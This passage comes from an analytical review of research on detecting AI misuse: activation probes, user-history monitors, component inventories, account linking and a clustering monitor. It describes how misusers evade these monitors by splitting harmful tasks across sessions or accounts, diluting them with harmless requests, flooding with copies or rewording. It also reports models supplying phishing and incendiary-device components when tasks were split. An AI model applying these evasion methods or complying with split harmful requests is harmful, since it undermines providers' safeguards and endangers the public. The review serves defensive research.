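Every method Alfano and colleagues tested became worse at ranking passages as the preceding text grew longer. They measured this only on the simulated transcripts, so that a change in data source could not cause the decline. The Iris probe had the highest estimated score at every length.

The researchers do not attribute the effect to length alone, because late passages in a long session also differ in content from early ones. A session might begin with a plain request and end with small technical steps that would be hard to judge in a session of any length. In the simulated environments, an AI model invented the tool results, which can begin to contradict earlier events as a session goes on. Only 29 transcripts had passages with at least 128,000 tokens before them, so the estimate for the longest sessions is imprecise. A better test would place the same harmful passage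 after different amounts of harmless text.

Training data can make the problem worse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that earlier probes failed when Google moved them from short inputs to long ones, and that new designs and more varied training data helped. The Iris probe was trained on long transcripts, with a median length of 18,600 tokens, about the same as in the test set. This may partly explain why it held up better.

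### False alarms over a session

As with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, small error rates add up over a long session. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a session of 200 harmless messages has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). To keep this chance at or below 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about 1 harmless message in 20,000. This is why Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of harmless transcripts flagged rather than the share of passages.

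Errors within a session are not independent. The paper's figures imply that the harmless test transcripts had about 13 labelled passages each, and 0.8% of these passages were flagged. If the errors had been independent, about 10% of transcripts would have contained a false alarm, but only 5.4% did. The false alarms were concentrated in fewer transcripts, probably those in which legitimate work resembled an attack. Most users would therefore see fewer false alarms than a calculation assuming independence predicts, while some security professionals might see them repeatedly.

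Ordinary programming caused far fewer alarms. Alfano and colleagues ran the probe, with the same thresholds, on 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to a million tokens from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. The probe flagged 18 of them (0.56%). Among the text classifiers, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged three, Kimi K3 flagged one and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none.

However, the probe scored every token, and any one score could set off an alarm. The text classifiers rated each session as a whole, using thresholds set for that purpose, and split only the 217 longest sessions into parts. The classifiers therefore had far fewer opportunities to make a mistake, but they could not have stopped an agent partway through. SWE-chat's harmless sessions can't be used to measure how much misuse the classifiers would have missed with these settings.

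If 1 session in 10,000 were harmful and the probe still found 94% of those, even a false-positive rate of 0.56% would produce about 60 false alarms for every true one. At the stricter setting, the probe flagged only three coding sessions and found 80% of harmful test transcripts, which would mean about 11 false alarms for every true one. A rate based on three sessions is very uncertain, but it suggests a provider could afford to send flagged sessions to a second, more expensive monitor.

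### Isolated requests and outside attacks

Text classifiers have an advantage when there is no long session to follow. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from Meta's CyberSecEval, the Iris probe had the highest overall AUC (0.962), but all three text classifiers did better at false-positive rates below 10%, with partial AUCs of 0.877 to 0.893 compared with 0.867 for the probe. With the stricter thresholds, the probe found 68% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 found 58% and flagged 0.13%. The labels in this test did not come from the judge used to train the probe, which may be another reason the probe lost its lead.

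The researchers also replayed attacks from an automated system run by the security company Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attacks on Beam succeeded. Only 0.56% succeeded and escaped the probe, which caught most of the others before Beam began to answer. But the attacking system got no feedback from the probe, so it could not learn to avoid it. For 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested, at least one successful attack still escaped the probe.

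### The cost of running the probe

The probe needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token, while Beam needs roughly 46 billion. Scoring adds more overhead in practice than you would expect from these counts, because the system has to schedule the scoring and hold back each token until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead with 64 simultaneous users and Beam running on four GPUs, the chips that do the computation.

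| Arrangement | Loss of total output | Median wait for the first token | Median time for a full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | 288 ms | 3.16 s |
| Probe shares one of the four GPUs | 4.8% | 385 ms | 3.72 s |
| Probe has a fifth GPU | 0.6% | not stated | 3.50 s |

The paper's abstract gives the 0.6% figure and mentions the additional GPU. However, output per GPU falls by about 20% (1 − 0.994 × 4/5) because there are five GPUs instead of four. Sharing a GPU is therefore cheaper in this arrangement, and the fifth GPU mainly makes the response faster.

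Providers can run a probe on everything and a text monitor only on what the probe flags. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed such systems by then. This arrangement suits the strengths each method showed in Reflection's tests, but it can't catch anything the probe misses.

A probe works only for someone who controls the model. Reflection would have to train a new probe for a different model, and a misuser who runs Beam's published weights on private machines can leave the probe out. The Iris probe's memory also resets with every conversation, so nothing carries over when a user splits a task across several sessions.

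## One user's requests across separate conversations

A misuser who starts a new conversation for each part of a task leaves less evidence in each one. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this helps the misuser. They gave nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same tasks in three forms. The tasks involved phishing or making an incendiary device, and an expert had divided each one into parts beforehand.

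| Form | What the model could see | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | All the parts at once | 18.7% |
| One conversation | Each part in turn, with everything before it | 26% |
| Separate sessions | One part, plus any earlier result it needed | 37.4% |

The experiment had 1,080 runs, 20 for each combination of model, domain and form. In the separate sessions, each part went to a fresh copy of the model, and a second AI model played the user until the part was finished. A judge model then counted how many components of the harmful product the combined outputs contained. A run succeeded if it produced at least half of them, which means that many of the successes were unfinished products.

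Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the parts moved from one prompt to one conversation to separate sessions. Isak and Dressman suggest that models recognise the combined purpose more easily when all the parts are in view. This is plausible, but part of the rise may have occurred because the simulated user could keep talking until each part was finished, while a single prompt leaves no room for second attempts.

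The paper states that the 95% confidence intervals of the three averages do not overlap, but a simple calculation with 360 runs per form gives intervals of about 15–23%, 21–31% and 32–42%, so the first two overlap slightly. The rise from one conversation to separate sessions is clearer. The intervals describe only these nine models on two tasks, and other tasks could give quite different results.

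Splitting the task made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, but that doesn't make them safe. Across the three forms, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced several of the phishing components in nearly half of its runs, so it often helped whether or not the task was split. Splitting also made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its component scores were too low for even one success. In about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's phishing runs, the judge credited it with a quality of an item it had never produced, so other models' scores may also be slightly too high.

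Success in this experiment does not show that the user gained an ability they lacked. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) designed a test to measure such gains in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They collected 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and that a small open-weight model cannot answer. The small model split each question into innocent-looking ones, asked a stronger model those, and worked out an answer from the replies. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, asking directly produced 1.3% correct answers, the best jailbreak 18.7% and splitting 50.6%. Guessing among four options would produce 25%.

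When Brown and colleagues replaced the small model with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, it answered 73% correctly with or without GPT-5's help. Splitting a task therefore helps an attacker most when the model they can run privately is much weaker than the one a provider guards.

### The most suspicious requests in a user's history

Brown and colleagues also tested how well a monitor could recognise the split requests. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small guard model, to distinguish between requests derived from the refused questions and requests derived from questions that models normally answer. Its AUC was 0.60, only a little better than guessing, and rose to 0.76 after the researchers trained the model on a fifth of the examples. Jailbreak prompts were easier to recognise, with AUCs of 0.71 before training and 0.89 after.

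These figures are much lower than the 0.904 that Pramod and colleagues' single-message monitor reached on split tasks. The harmless examples probably explain much of the gap. The split-task benchmark used ordinary jobs for an agent, whereas Brown and colleagues took their examples from a dataset about hazardous subjects, so their test is closer to telling a misuser from a biologist than from the general public.

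To address this, the researchers judged users instead of requests. The trained guard model scores each request, and the system keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a judge model reads the list, ordered from most to least suspicious, and classifies the user as harmful or not. If the user is classified as harmful, the system refuses everything they send afterwards. The researchers tested this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 requests each.

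| Judge model | AUC on single requests | AUC on users, from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B (small, trained for the task) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B (larger, general-purpose) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single requests but improved far more when given the list. Working out how thirty requests might fit together seems to take more general ability than scoring one, so a provider that wants to use histories may need a stronger model as the judge.

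Both gains are smaller than simple arithmetic would suggest, because requests from one task are not independent and the simulated misusers also sent harmless ones. If single requests were scored with an AUC of 0.76, and the scores were independent and followed bell curves, adding up ten scores would give an AUC of about 0.99 for distinguishing a user who sent ten harmful requests from one who sent ten harmless ones.

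Selecting each user's 30 most suspicious requests makes heavy users look worse than light users who do the same kind of work. The list contains everything sent by a user with 30 requests, but only the most suspicious 7.5% for a user with 400. A judge that doesn't account for the length of the history will therefore tend to flag a provider's most active customers, even if they are honest.

### How harmless requests dilute the evidence

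A simpler monitor would read a user's most recent requests. Brown and colleagues set the number at 30, with each new request replacing the oldest. They found that this works when about half of a misuser's requests are harmful, but fails when the misuser sends many harmless ones in between. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the latest 30 contain no harmful request 74% of the time (0.99³⁰).

In a list of a user's most suspicious requests, a harmless request displaces a harmful one only if it has a higher score. This helps even if the scores aren't very accurate. Suppose a user has made 400 requests, four of them harmful, and the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.76. On average, the 30 highest-scoring requests would include 1.3 of the four harmful ones, compared with 0.3 for the 30 latest. That is over four times as many, but the list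 would still miss most of the harmful requests.

Brown and colleagues chose 30 because they assumed that a monitor could read about 32,000 tokens. Some models can now read a million, so a provider could give the monitor the entire history of most users. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested whether this solves the problem. The test had 26 attacks, each spread over roughly 20 to 40 short sessions, and 28 harmless histories, half of which were realistic and shared features with the attacks.

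Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every case in three ways: one session at a time, from the full log of the user's messages, and from a list of 50 messages that a ranking program selected. Another model created a second, harder version of the attacks by rewording sessions that had looked suspicious on their own.

| What the model read | Attacks caught, first version | Attacks caught, reworded version | False alarms on look-alikes |
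|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

No log filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so the model could see all the evidence. Yet in six of the reworded attacks, it flagged at least one session when it read that session alone but cleared the full log that contained it. Azarafrooz suggests that a long run of routine work makes a few odd sessions look like noise. Harmless requests can therefore weaken a monitor's judgement even when the whole log fits in its context window.

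The full log was still useful. In twelve of the reworded attacks, the model flagged none of the sessions when it read each one separately, but it caught five of these attacks when it read the full log. It also raised fewer false alarms on the full log than on separate sessions, partly because it had one chance per user to make a mistake instead of 20 to 40.

The selected messages gave the best results, but the experiment was small. In the reworded version, the model detected seven attacks from the list that it missed in the full log, and missed one that it detected in the full log. The model also received different instructions for the list, so the selection may not explain all of the improvement. Many of the attacks were attempts to manipulate a company's agent over time, which is somewhat different from a customer using a model to prepare a crime.

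In other figures from Brown and colleagues, dilution seems to hardly affect their list, but the comparison with the classifier for single requests is uneven. With the threshold set to catch 90% of misusers, the list's precision was 19% when 1 in 10 of a misuser's requests was harmful and 17% when only 1 in 4,000 was. The classifier's precision fell from 16% to almost zero. As harmful requests become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the requests in the test, which automatically lowers the classifier's precision, while the share of users who are misusers can stay the same.

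The 17% is also a doubtful measure of detection. If those histories had at most 400 requests, as in the main experiment, then at least nine in ten of the "misusers" had sent no harmful requests. No monitor could recognise them, so it could reach 90% recall only by flagging most users. Its precision would then be close to the share of misusers in the test. The AUCs are better evidence that the list helps. The researchers acknowledge that enough harmless traffic still causes many false alarms.

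Using the list takes fairly little storage and computation, since the provider stores a few requests per user and runs one more model call. The amount of computation depends partly on how often the list changes. A provider can reuse earlier computation while the beginning of a text stays the same, but a new request near the top of a ranked list changes almost everything after it. Azarafrooz measured how much of the list's beginning stayed the same from one reading to the next and found a value of 0.44, where 1 would mean no change.

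### An inventory of components

Isak and Dressman's own detector, also called Magnet, stores what a user has obtained instead of what the user has asked. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks every component as present (1) or absent (0). The row of marks for session *j* is a vector *v*ⱼ, and the user's inventory after *n* sessions is

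*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ.

A component is in the inventory if at least one session produced it. The following invented example has five components, A to E, and four sessions.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Inventory** | **1** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

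If the provider flags users who have 60% of the components, it flags this user after session 4, when the user has three of the five. Session 2 was about something else and added no components. Component A appeared twice but counts once. A hundred more sessions like session 2 would not lower the count, because nothing removes a mark.

The flag also shows which components the user has and which are missing, so a reviewer can check the reason for it. However, the user already has three components by then, and a ban does not take them back. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but flag more people who needed only one or two of the components for something else.

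If marks are permanent, false ones accumulate. Suppose the model wrongly marks each component in 0.5% of harmless sessions, independently. After 200 sessions, an honest user has a 63% chance of a false mark for any given component (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) and a 74% chance of false marks for at least three of the five components. A provider could let marks expire or require stronger evidence for each one. But a patient misuser could wait for earlier marks to expire, so the provider would have to decide how slow an attack it wants to catch.

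### How the detectors compared

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other, which they call compression, was based on Azarafrooz's list. It selected the 20 messages from a user's history that most resembled descriptions of known attacks, and a model gave one verdict on them. All three detectors used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

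The researchers summarised precision and recall in a single number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector with 96.2% precision and 44.6% recall has an F1 of 61.0%, well below their ordinary average of 70.4%.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
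| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

These percentages fit a test with 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases. If so, the per-session detector caught 75 attacks, the compressed history 121 and Magnet 126. Both methods that used the history caught many more attacks than the per-session detector, but they differed from each other by only five. The experiment is therefore good evidence for looking across sessions but weak evidence that an inventory is better than a list.

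The researchers' labelling of the scenarios may also have favoured Magnet. They treated an attack as successful if it produced at least half of a list of components, and they used failed attacks as some of the harmless cases. Magnet also counts components, so it measured something close to the label. The other detectors had to classify the material as malicious or not, and they could reasonably have flagged a failed attack as malicious.

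Isak and Dressman expected the compressed history to be more vulnerable to dilution and flooding. But when they added harmless sessions, all three detectors kept roughly the same F1. The paper's introduction, however, says the compressed history became worse. In another test, they repeated messages from one session of an attack many times, which could fill the list of 20 with copies.

| Copies | Recall, compressed history | Recall, Magnet |
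|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Copies cannot remove a mark from an inventory, so Magnet's drop from 73% to 62% presumably reflects variation in how the model read the sessions. Differences of about ten points in this table may therefore mean little. The compressed history's fall at 20 and 25 copies is larger and has an obvious cause. The obvious remedy is to delete near-identical messages before choosing the 20.

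If we read the percentages the same way, Magnet wrongly flagged 6 of the 168 harmless cases, or 3.6%. If 1 user in 10,000 misused the system, Magnet would produce about 480 false flags for every true one, and the per-session detector would produce about 400. Either could select histories for a more careful check, but neither is accurate enough to justify banning a user.

### Capability or intent

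Isak and Dressman argue that a monitor should track capability, meaning what a user has obtained, separately from intent. A user can lie about the purpose of a request, as the people in the Cisco Talos logs did, but an attack still needs working components. A false explanation may make a request sound harmless without changing what the user obtains, so there is good reason not to let it override the evidence in the outputs.

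The argument is much weaker when honest people need the same components. Much of what a phishing kit contains is also part of an ordinary website with user accounts, and a web developer may build all of those shared parts in separate sessions over a month. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is a phisher, and 1 in 100 is a developer whose normal work includes enough of the inventory to trigger a flag. The provider would then flag about 100 developers for each phisher, so at most about 1% of flagged users would be phishers. A longer history would not distinguish developers from phishers, just as it would not distinguish security testers from intruders.

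The comparison on 336 scenarios did not test this. Its harmless cases came from failed attacks and from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers drew the conversations at random, so few are likely to show a developer gathering these components. A fairer test would include people who build login systems, run phishing drills or study fire safety, and report how often the detector flags each group.

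To distinguish the developer from the phisher, a provider needs evidence of purpose, such as whether the site imitates an organisation the user has no connection to. That evidence can appear in the outputs, as with the briefings Claude wrote for the Moscow purchasing manager, or in the user's own messages, which Magnet does not read.

Isak and Dressman still want providers to monitor intent, but as a separate signal, so that a monitor for intent can fail without disabling the monitor for capability. This seems right, but the two signals suit different decisions. A nearly complete inventory is a reason to examine a user's history more closely, while evidence of purpose should usually determine whether to restrict the user. Capability alone might justify a restriction for the few products so dangerous that a provider would refuse them to almost everyone.

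The inventory also depends on how well experts have listed the components. Computer security already has a similar resource in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Experts have to choose how specific to make each entry, because a broad entry matches a lot of legitimate work and a narrow one misses components that do the same job in another way. Attacks that nobody has listed go undetected. A misuser who gets some components from a search engine or another provider's model may also stay below the threshold.

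Some misuse, such as click farming, consists of repeating one harmless action thousands of times, and Magnet would count that action only once. Ignoring repetition protects the inventory from copied messages, but it also removes the main evidence of click fraud or spam. Isak and Dressman studied only two domains, and in both the user assembles a product from distinct parts. Their method may work well for similar tasks, but a provider would need another method to detect misuse that relies on repetition.

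### How OpenAI uses earlier conversations

ChatGPT already uses evidence from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In May they covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might later explore biology and cybersecurity.

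In OpenAI's tests with several conversations per user, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses rose by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after, so readers can't tell how many dangerous responses remained. Testers had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes do little to worsen responses for most users, but it is weak evidence about people who often discuss violence for good reasons, such as crime writers.

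The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a later conversation may contain nothing that would correct a mistaken note. If a novelist asks about a stabbing for a plot and the note records only an interest in stabbing, ChatGPT might treat the novelist's next question about knives as a warning sign. The notes last for a limited time, which reduces both this risk and the amount of sensitive information OpenAI stores.

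By September OpenAI had also improved how its safeguards against cyber misuse handle context across conversations for its Astra model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk and gives its monitors more context for high-risk users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message revealed the user's intent.

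Reading more history only for high-risk users saves money and spares most customers a closer look. But something has to mark an account as high-risk first, and a careful misuser whose sessions all look ordinary may never get the monitoring that would connect them. A cheap record for every user, such as a Magnet inventory, could help choose which accounts to examine across sessions. It needs only one mark per component, although a reviewer would still need some of the original text to check whether a mark was right.

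The stricter treatment also affects people whom OpenAI has misjudged. A security researcher who makes many legitimate requests that look alarming could receive a higher risk rating, and then more refusals. If the monitors count those refusals as further signs of risk, they would raise the rating again. OpenAI does not report how many high-risk accounts belong to honest users.

OpenAI has people review accounts that its systems flag. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, and their access to user information is limited. They can correct an automated system that has misread a joke or a piece of fiction, but only if they see the relevant parts of the history. Users can appeal against a ban.

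### One stable identity per user

All of these methods require the provider to know which conversations belong to the same person. Brown and colleagues assume that a provider can link a user's requests through a stable identifier, such as an account. Isak and Dressman likewise assume one user ID and an attacker who does not spread the work over several accounts. In the example with five components, a misuser who ran session 3 on a second account would leave two components on each account, below the threshold of three.

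A case in Canada shows that the assumption can fail even for a user the provider has already banned. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its automated system had detected the account, and reviewers had found a policy violation but no credible and imminent plan that met its threshold for telling the police. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the perpetrator had also used a second account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

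A monitor that starts a new history for each account would have had no record of the earlier violation when it checked the second account. The letter does not describe what the second account contained, so we can't tell whether a linked history would have led to a warning. It does show that banning an account and keeping track of a person are separate problems. OpenAI promised to improve its detection of repeat violators.

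Brown and colleagues argue that user-level monitoring is worthwhile even though people can open new accounts. Each new account takes time to set up and may require another means of payment or proof of identity, and switching accounts can look unusual. They suggest that providers could make disposable identities harder to obtain, perhaps by using the identity checks that banks already carry out. This would make user histories more complete, but honest users would lose some anonymity.

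The opposite mistake is to treat several people as one. Five colleagues who share an account may each obtain one component for unrelated reasons, and their combined inventory would look like one person's finished attack. The problem is worse when a company builds an app on a provider's model and sends all its customers' requests through a single account. With thousands of customers, the account's inventory would eventually fill up even if everyone were honest. The provider would need the company to send a separate identifier for each customer, which could be a random code instead of a name.

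## Linking activity across many accounts

If a misuser spreads requests across enough accounts, a monitor that keeps a separate history for each account won't have enough evidence in any one of them. A monitor can instead group requests by what they are about, regardless of which account sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

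To create examples of misuse spread across accounts, the researchers first had a weak open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, supervise copies of a stronger model, GPT-5.2. Each copy worked in a separate session and saw only one small job. The weak model solved none of ten hard security exercises alone, but it solved 37–40% of them with this help. A stronger supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90% alone and did no better when it handed out disguised jobs. As in the biology test, dividing the work mainly helps people whose own model is weak.

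An ordinary monitor, which reads one session at a time, caught nearly every attack split into steps within a single session but only about a fifth of those spread over separate sessions. The spread-out attacks could take more than twice as many actions before detection, and by then the agents had essentially finished breaking in.

### How the monitor groups requests

The new monitor handles each request in four steps.

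1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a long list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster, meaning a group of similar earlier requests. The request joins the nearest cluster and shifts its centre slightly, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
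4. If the request is suspicious, or its cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier texts in the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request.

If neither condition in the fourth step holds, the request goes ahead. The closeness of an embedding *e* to a centre *c* is their inner product,

*e*₁*c*₁ + *e*₂*c*₂ + … + *e*_d*c*_d,

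where *d* is the number of values in each list. With only two values, a request at (0.8, 0.6) has a closeness of 0.96 to a centre at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.8 to a centre at (1, 0). If the system requires at least 0.9, the request joins the first cluster.

To decide whether a cluster has enough evidence, the system removes duplicates, adds the highest few scores and compares the total with a threshold. It also requires several texts to exceed a minimum score. In the following invented example, the system adds the three highest scores, and a review requires a total of at least 1.5 and three scores above 0.4.

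| Request | Account | Score | Total of the three highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | C | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | D | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | E | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The fifth request triggers a review, although no score is high and no account has sent more than one request. Because only the highest scores count, a thousand requests that each score 0.1 would never trigger a review. But a cluster with thousands of harmless requests is more likely to contain three high scores by chance than a cluster with ten. Subjects with many requests therefore trigger more reviews, much as heavy users look worse when a monitor reads only their most suspicious requests.

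### Why cluster centres are cheaper

Comparing each new request with cluster centres takes less computation than comparing it with every past transcript. If each embedding has *d* values, comparing a request with *N* transcripts takes about *d* × *N* multiplications. Comparing it with *M* cluster centres takes about *d* × *M*, plus a little work to rank the results. For example, with a million transcripts in 2,000 clusters and 1,000 values per embedding, using the centres would reduce the number of multiplications per request from a billion to two million.

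Regrouping all the transcripts for each request would take far more computation, because it means comparing them with one another. The number of multiplications grows with *N*² and would be about 10¹⁵ here. The new monitor avoids this by updating one cluster at a time and merging clusters that keep receiving the same requests.

A cluster's centre is an average, so the system can use it to tell that a request belongs with others but not to recover what any of them contained. The system therefore also stores the suspicious texts for the language model to read. In the researchers' tests, stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters. A provider with varied traffic would have more clusters, and so need more storage, than one whose customers mostly do the same few things.

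### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks in a stream of harmless sessions from coding agents and web tasks. They repeated the test five times with different harmless sessions. Both the ordinary monitor and the new one used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, as the judge.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
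|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The gain is clearest in the last two rows. To catch 85% of campaigns, the ordinary monitor had to refuse something in more than twice as many harmless conversations. At the stricter setting, the gain was about eleven points, or only five or six campaigns out of 50.

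The ordinary monitor's 75% seems to contradict the earlier finding that it caught only a fifth of such attacks, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. The tests used different sets of tasks and possibly different thresholds, so the one-fifth figure shows how much harder these attacks are to catch than attacks in one session, but it isn't a general detection rate.

The two percentage columns also measure different things. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, so a campaign spread over several conversations gives the monitor several chances to catch it. The paper mentions 272 harmful conversations as an example. If these made up the 50 campaigns, each campaign had about five. A monitor that refused 1.47% of conversations at random would then catch about 8% of the campaigns, so chance explains little of the result. But one refusal doesn't end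 a campaign, because the other accounts can continue until somebody traces them.

If harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones a hundred to one, there would be 27,200 harmless conversations alongside the 272 harmful ones. The stateful monitor's stricter setting would catch about 33 campaigns and interrupt about 400 harmless conversations, or about twelve for each campaign caught.

Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of misuse. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the same rates held, the monitor would interrupt about 1,200 harmless conversations for each campaign it caught. The rates would probably get worse, because more harmless requests would land in each cluster. When the stateful monitor was set to catch about 85% of campaigns, its false positive rate already rose from roughly 3% with ten times as much harmless traffic as harmful to 4.3% with a hundred times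 as much. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

### Speed and delay

The researchers also measured how many turns attackers completed before the first refusal. At a hundred to one, the stateful monitor reduced this number from 37.2 to 25.4, a drop of a little over 30%. These figures appear to describe the slowest 1% of cases. Undetected campaigns count at their full length, and the ordinary monitor missed 32% of campaigns at this setting, compared with 15% for the stateful one. Much of the apparent speedup may therefore come from catching more campaigns rather than from catching each one sooner.

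For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to the ordinary monitor's, because few requests had to wait for a language model to read a cluster. In a service with a million requests a day, the remaining 1% would be 10,000 requests. Security testers and others who often send suspicious requests would wait more often than most people.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which an outside attacker normally can't.

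The exercise exposed two weaknesses. Related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review, so the final version looks at several nearby clusters together. Ambiguous texts could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms, so the researchers changed how the system selects its evidence. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which attackers tried to mislead the language model that reads the clusters, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation.

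The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related text built up in other sessions. Within the current session, the flagging rate was higher with 2,000 to 8,000 tokens of earlier text than with less, but didn't rise further beyond that. The same pattern appeared in ordinary jailbreaks, which the monitor was not designed to catch, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak in new sessions and under new user IDs.

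A few thousand tokens may be enough to show what a session is about, and another session can show that someone else is working on the same thing. But the comparison has two weaknesses. The language model reads shortened extracts, which may leave out much of the longer conversations. The amount of text in other sessions also wasn't controlled. Attackers who kept failing would open more sessions and leave more suspicious text, and they may have been easier to catch anyway.

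The result also does not show what happens to an honest user when related text builds up. Participants could work in isolated copies of the monitor's memory that were not filled with ordinary users' requests, and Brown and colleagues report no false-positive rate.

### Innocent users in a suspicious cluster

Embeddings can show that two requests are about similar things, but not that the people who sent them know each other. When a company announces a serious flaw in widely used software, thousands of administrators may ask that same day how to test for it. Their requests would form a tight cluster with moderately high scores, as would requests from a criminal group exploiting the flaw.

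The language model is supposed to separate these cases. Its instructions are to allow requests when the evidence is defensive, educational or confined to one session, and not to refuse merely because someone mentions vulnerabilities or competitions. But under the same instructions, repeated offensive steps in different sessions count as strong evidence of systematic misuse, which is true only if unrelated people seldom take the same steps. For example, thirty students in a class who attack the same practice server will take nearly identical steps from thirty accounts.

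If one campaign and twenty such classes each produced a cluster that the model judged to be coordinated misuse, only 1 of the 21 flagged clusters would be a campaign, and up to 600 students would have requests refused. More requests from each class would strengthen the apparent pattern without improving the judgement. Sun and colleagues prove that the same limit applies when the records are identical.

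Other evidence could show whether accounts belong together. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the disguised connections behind the accounts linked them. A file produced by one account that appeared in another account's request an hour later would also suggest a link, since strangers rarely have each other's unpublished files, although colleagues do. In the tested system, the language model receives a score, a session label and a text extract for each piece of evidence. A provider could add payment details, network connections and shared files, which would probably help much more than a larger number of similar requests.

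Linking accounts can also be unfair to individual users. In the invented example with five accounts, the person behind account E may be refused because of what A, B and D wrote. That person can't see the other accounts' requests, so they can't explain how their own differs. Refusing one request is a fairly mild mistake, since the user can often try again, but banning the account for the same reason would be hard to defend. A cluster flag is better used to start an investigation into how the accounts are connected, except where the next step could do serious damage.

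### What the test counted as misuse

The attacks in the evaluation were security exercises, including capture-the-flag tasks, in which participants break into systems built for practice to find hidden text. Brown and colleagues told the monitors to treat these exercises as forbidden, which let them test realistic attacks without harming anyone. They don't argue that providers should refuse such exercises, and the language model's instructions include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

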